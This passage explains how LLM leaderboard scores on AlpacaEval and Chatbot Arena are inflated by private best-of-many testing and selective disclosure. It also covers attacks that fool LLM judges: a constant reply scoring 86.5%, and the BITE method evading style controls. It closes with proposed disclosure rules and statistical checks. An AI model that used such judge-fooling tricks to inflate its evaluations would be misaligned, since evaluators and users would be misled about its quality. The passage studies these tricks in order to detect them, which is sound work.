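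| Equally good versions tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |

An extra 2.3 points would have lifted the fourth-placed entry in Klu's list, the Gemma model at 76.73%, above the leader.

The example probably overstates the effect on AlpacaEval, because all ten versions answer the same 805 prompts. If those prompts happen to suit the whole family of models, every version's score rises together, and this shared rise does not add to the gain from picking the highest score. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, the effect falls to 1.6 points.

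Versions usually differ in quality as well. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten scores 3.3 points above the average version, and half of that gap is a real difference in quality. Users get this improvement without extra computation, because the released model still answers each prompt only once.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, using data on about two million comparisons. The researchers found that some companies tested many anonymous versions of a model before release and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers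 found no private versions from academic laboratories.

To estimate how much such testing helps, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores don't show a real difference. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, and two copies of one model would typically differ by about 12 points by chance. But a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained from that chance difference. The gap between the two 32B versions is a little more than twice its standard error, so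 part of it is probably real.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A gain of 100 points would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%, while a gain of 11 would raise it to 51.6%.

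A rough calculation supports the lower figure as the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. Luck matters more with fewer votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would score about 22 points too high. A gain of 100 points would require large differences between the versions, so much of it would be real.

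LMArena also argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly it disappears depends on how much weight Arena gives the old votes. If Arena counted old and new votes equally, 2,000 new ones would reduce an 11-point overstatement based on 3,000 votes to about 7 points. Counting only the new votes would remove the overstatement at once. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July, though it gave no reason in the changelog.

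Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and their complaint began with how Arena had sampled one of those models. LMArena was defending its own product. It says any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

In an earlier public reply, the leaderboard's operators said they publish a score only for the model that a provider releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that this doesn't address the main problem, because companies could still test dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

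### Llama 4 Maverick

In the case of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions privately and then made one model public in second place, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Another problem was that the Maverick entry on Arena differed from the version people could download. It was an "experimental" version that Meta had customised to suit human preferences. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its policy.

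More votes would not have corrected this error. They would have made the experimental model's score more precise without adding any information about the model users could download.

The rules hadn't prohibited either practice. The LMSYS (2024) policy, last updated in May of that year, already restricted the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. It also let providers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. It didn't mention testing several versions at once.

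Arena's current policy explicitly allows providers to test several private versions. If Arena tested a model before its release, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A provider that wants a score published during an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. These rules address the Maverick problem and reduce the effect of luck, but providers still don't have to publish the scores of versions they abandon.

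### Deliberate manipulation and the state of defences

Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval without trying to answer the prompts, by giving the same reply to all of them. In 2026, *Turning Bias into Bugs* reported that a method called BITE fooled judges in more than 65% of cases by changing only the style of answers, and that it evaded standard style controls.

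There is still little research on protecting judges. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. They found significant weaknesses in judge-based evaluation and describe the research as fragmented. Their classification has a category for attacks on judges, but its defence category covers judges that detect other threats, such as harmful content. It has no separate category for methods that protect the judge itself.

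The survey may have missed recent defences, because it included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. It also focuses on security, but a developer who uses best-of-N sampling may not intend to deceive anyone. A filter that looks for suspicious text would find little in a selected answer, since the model could have written the same answer on its first try.

### What an entry should disclose

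Leaderboard operators should ask developers for both the number of candidates and the name of the selector. N alone is a poor guide to the gain, since published gains from sixteen candidates vary widely. Developers should also say what data they used to train the selector, because a reward model trained on the judge's ratings can raise the score more than it improves the answers.

The most useful number is the single-answer score, measured with the same model, prompts and judge, because subtracting it from the selected score gives the gain from selection. Developers can exaggerate or understate that gain by choosing which single-answer score to subtract, as UltraLM's results showed, so they should also report the sampling settings and an average over several runs.

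Entries should also state how many versions the developer tried on the benchmark. Singh and colleagues go further and recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. A limit of three would reduce the effect of luck but not remove it. In the worked example, the best of three equal versions still looks 1.3 points better than it is. Publishing all the scores would let readers estimate the overstatement. On AlpacaEval, though, a developer can run the whole benchmark privately, so the maintainers cannot count the attempts.

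### Checks that could expose selection

If the model is public, outsiders can test for undisclosed selection by generating one new answer to each prompt and using a reward model to compare it with the answer the developer submitted. Without selection, the submitted answers should win about half the time, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points over 805 prompts. If the developer had used the same reward model to choose the better of two candidates, the submitted answers would win about 67% of the time.

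The test can work even if the outsiders guess the wrong selector. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the two reward models have a correlation of only 0.2 on answers to the same prompt. The best of sixteen candidates would still win about 60% of the time, more than five standard errors above 50%. Outsiders can run this test on AlpacaEval because contributors have to publish their answers. But the test doesn't work for a model that outsiders can't run, and a better system prompt or different sampling settings could produce the same result as selection.

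A second judge from another company can show whether the gain depends on the first judge's particular tastes. In the earlier example of a selector that shared a style preference with the judge, a second judge without that preference would show only half the gain, which is the real improvement in quality. The comparison should use the gain from selection, because judges differ in how generous they are overall. (The GPT-4.1 option that AlpacaEval's software gained in August 2025, according to Klu, comes from the same company as the original judge, so it's a weak choice for this purpose.)

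AlpacaEval's maintainers report in the PyPI documentation that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked a subset of models in exactly the same order. This suggests that large differences between models do not depend much on the choice of judge. However, scores can change by several points without changing the order, and the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured would be enough to reorder similar models.

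If the gain shrinks under a second judge, the selector was probably exploiting something specific to the first. If it doesn't shrink, the answers may be better, or both judges may share a bias or make the same errors about content. Developers could also start selecting for both judges once they know which ones a leaderboard uses.

Scoring an entry on new prompts removes the luck that comes from choosing the best of several versions. In the ten-version example, the winner's score would fall by 2.3 points on average on a new set of 805 prompts. However, even without selection, the same model's scores on two different prompt sets would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A leaderboard that re-scored every entry on new prompts would rank them more fairly, but it couldn't treat a drop in one entry's score as proof of selection.

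The maintainers could detect hand-picked answers by sending new prompts to the developer's public service. Keeping the baseline's answers secret would also stop the developer from running the exact official comparison on each candidate. But this check doesn't remove shared bias, because a reward model with the same biases as the judge would select answers just as well on new prompts.

Recent prompts also have to differ from the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Chatbot Arena prompts they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. With 70% Arena data in the mixture, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% with none. Its MMLU accuracy was 65.9% with the Arena data and 66.5% without it. LMArena objects that the result comes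 from a static benchmark with a language model as judge and doesn't apply to its human votes. For Arena-Hard, the result shows that a model can improve greatly on unseen prompts of a familiar kind without gaining knowledge.
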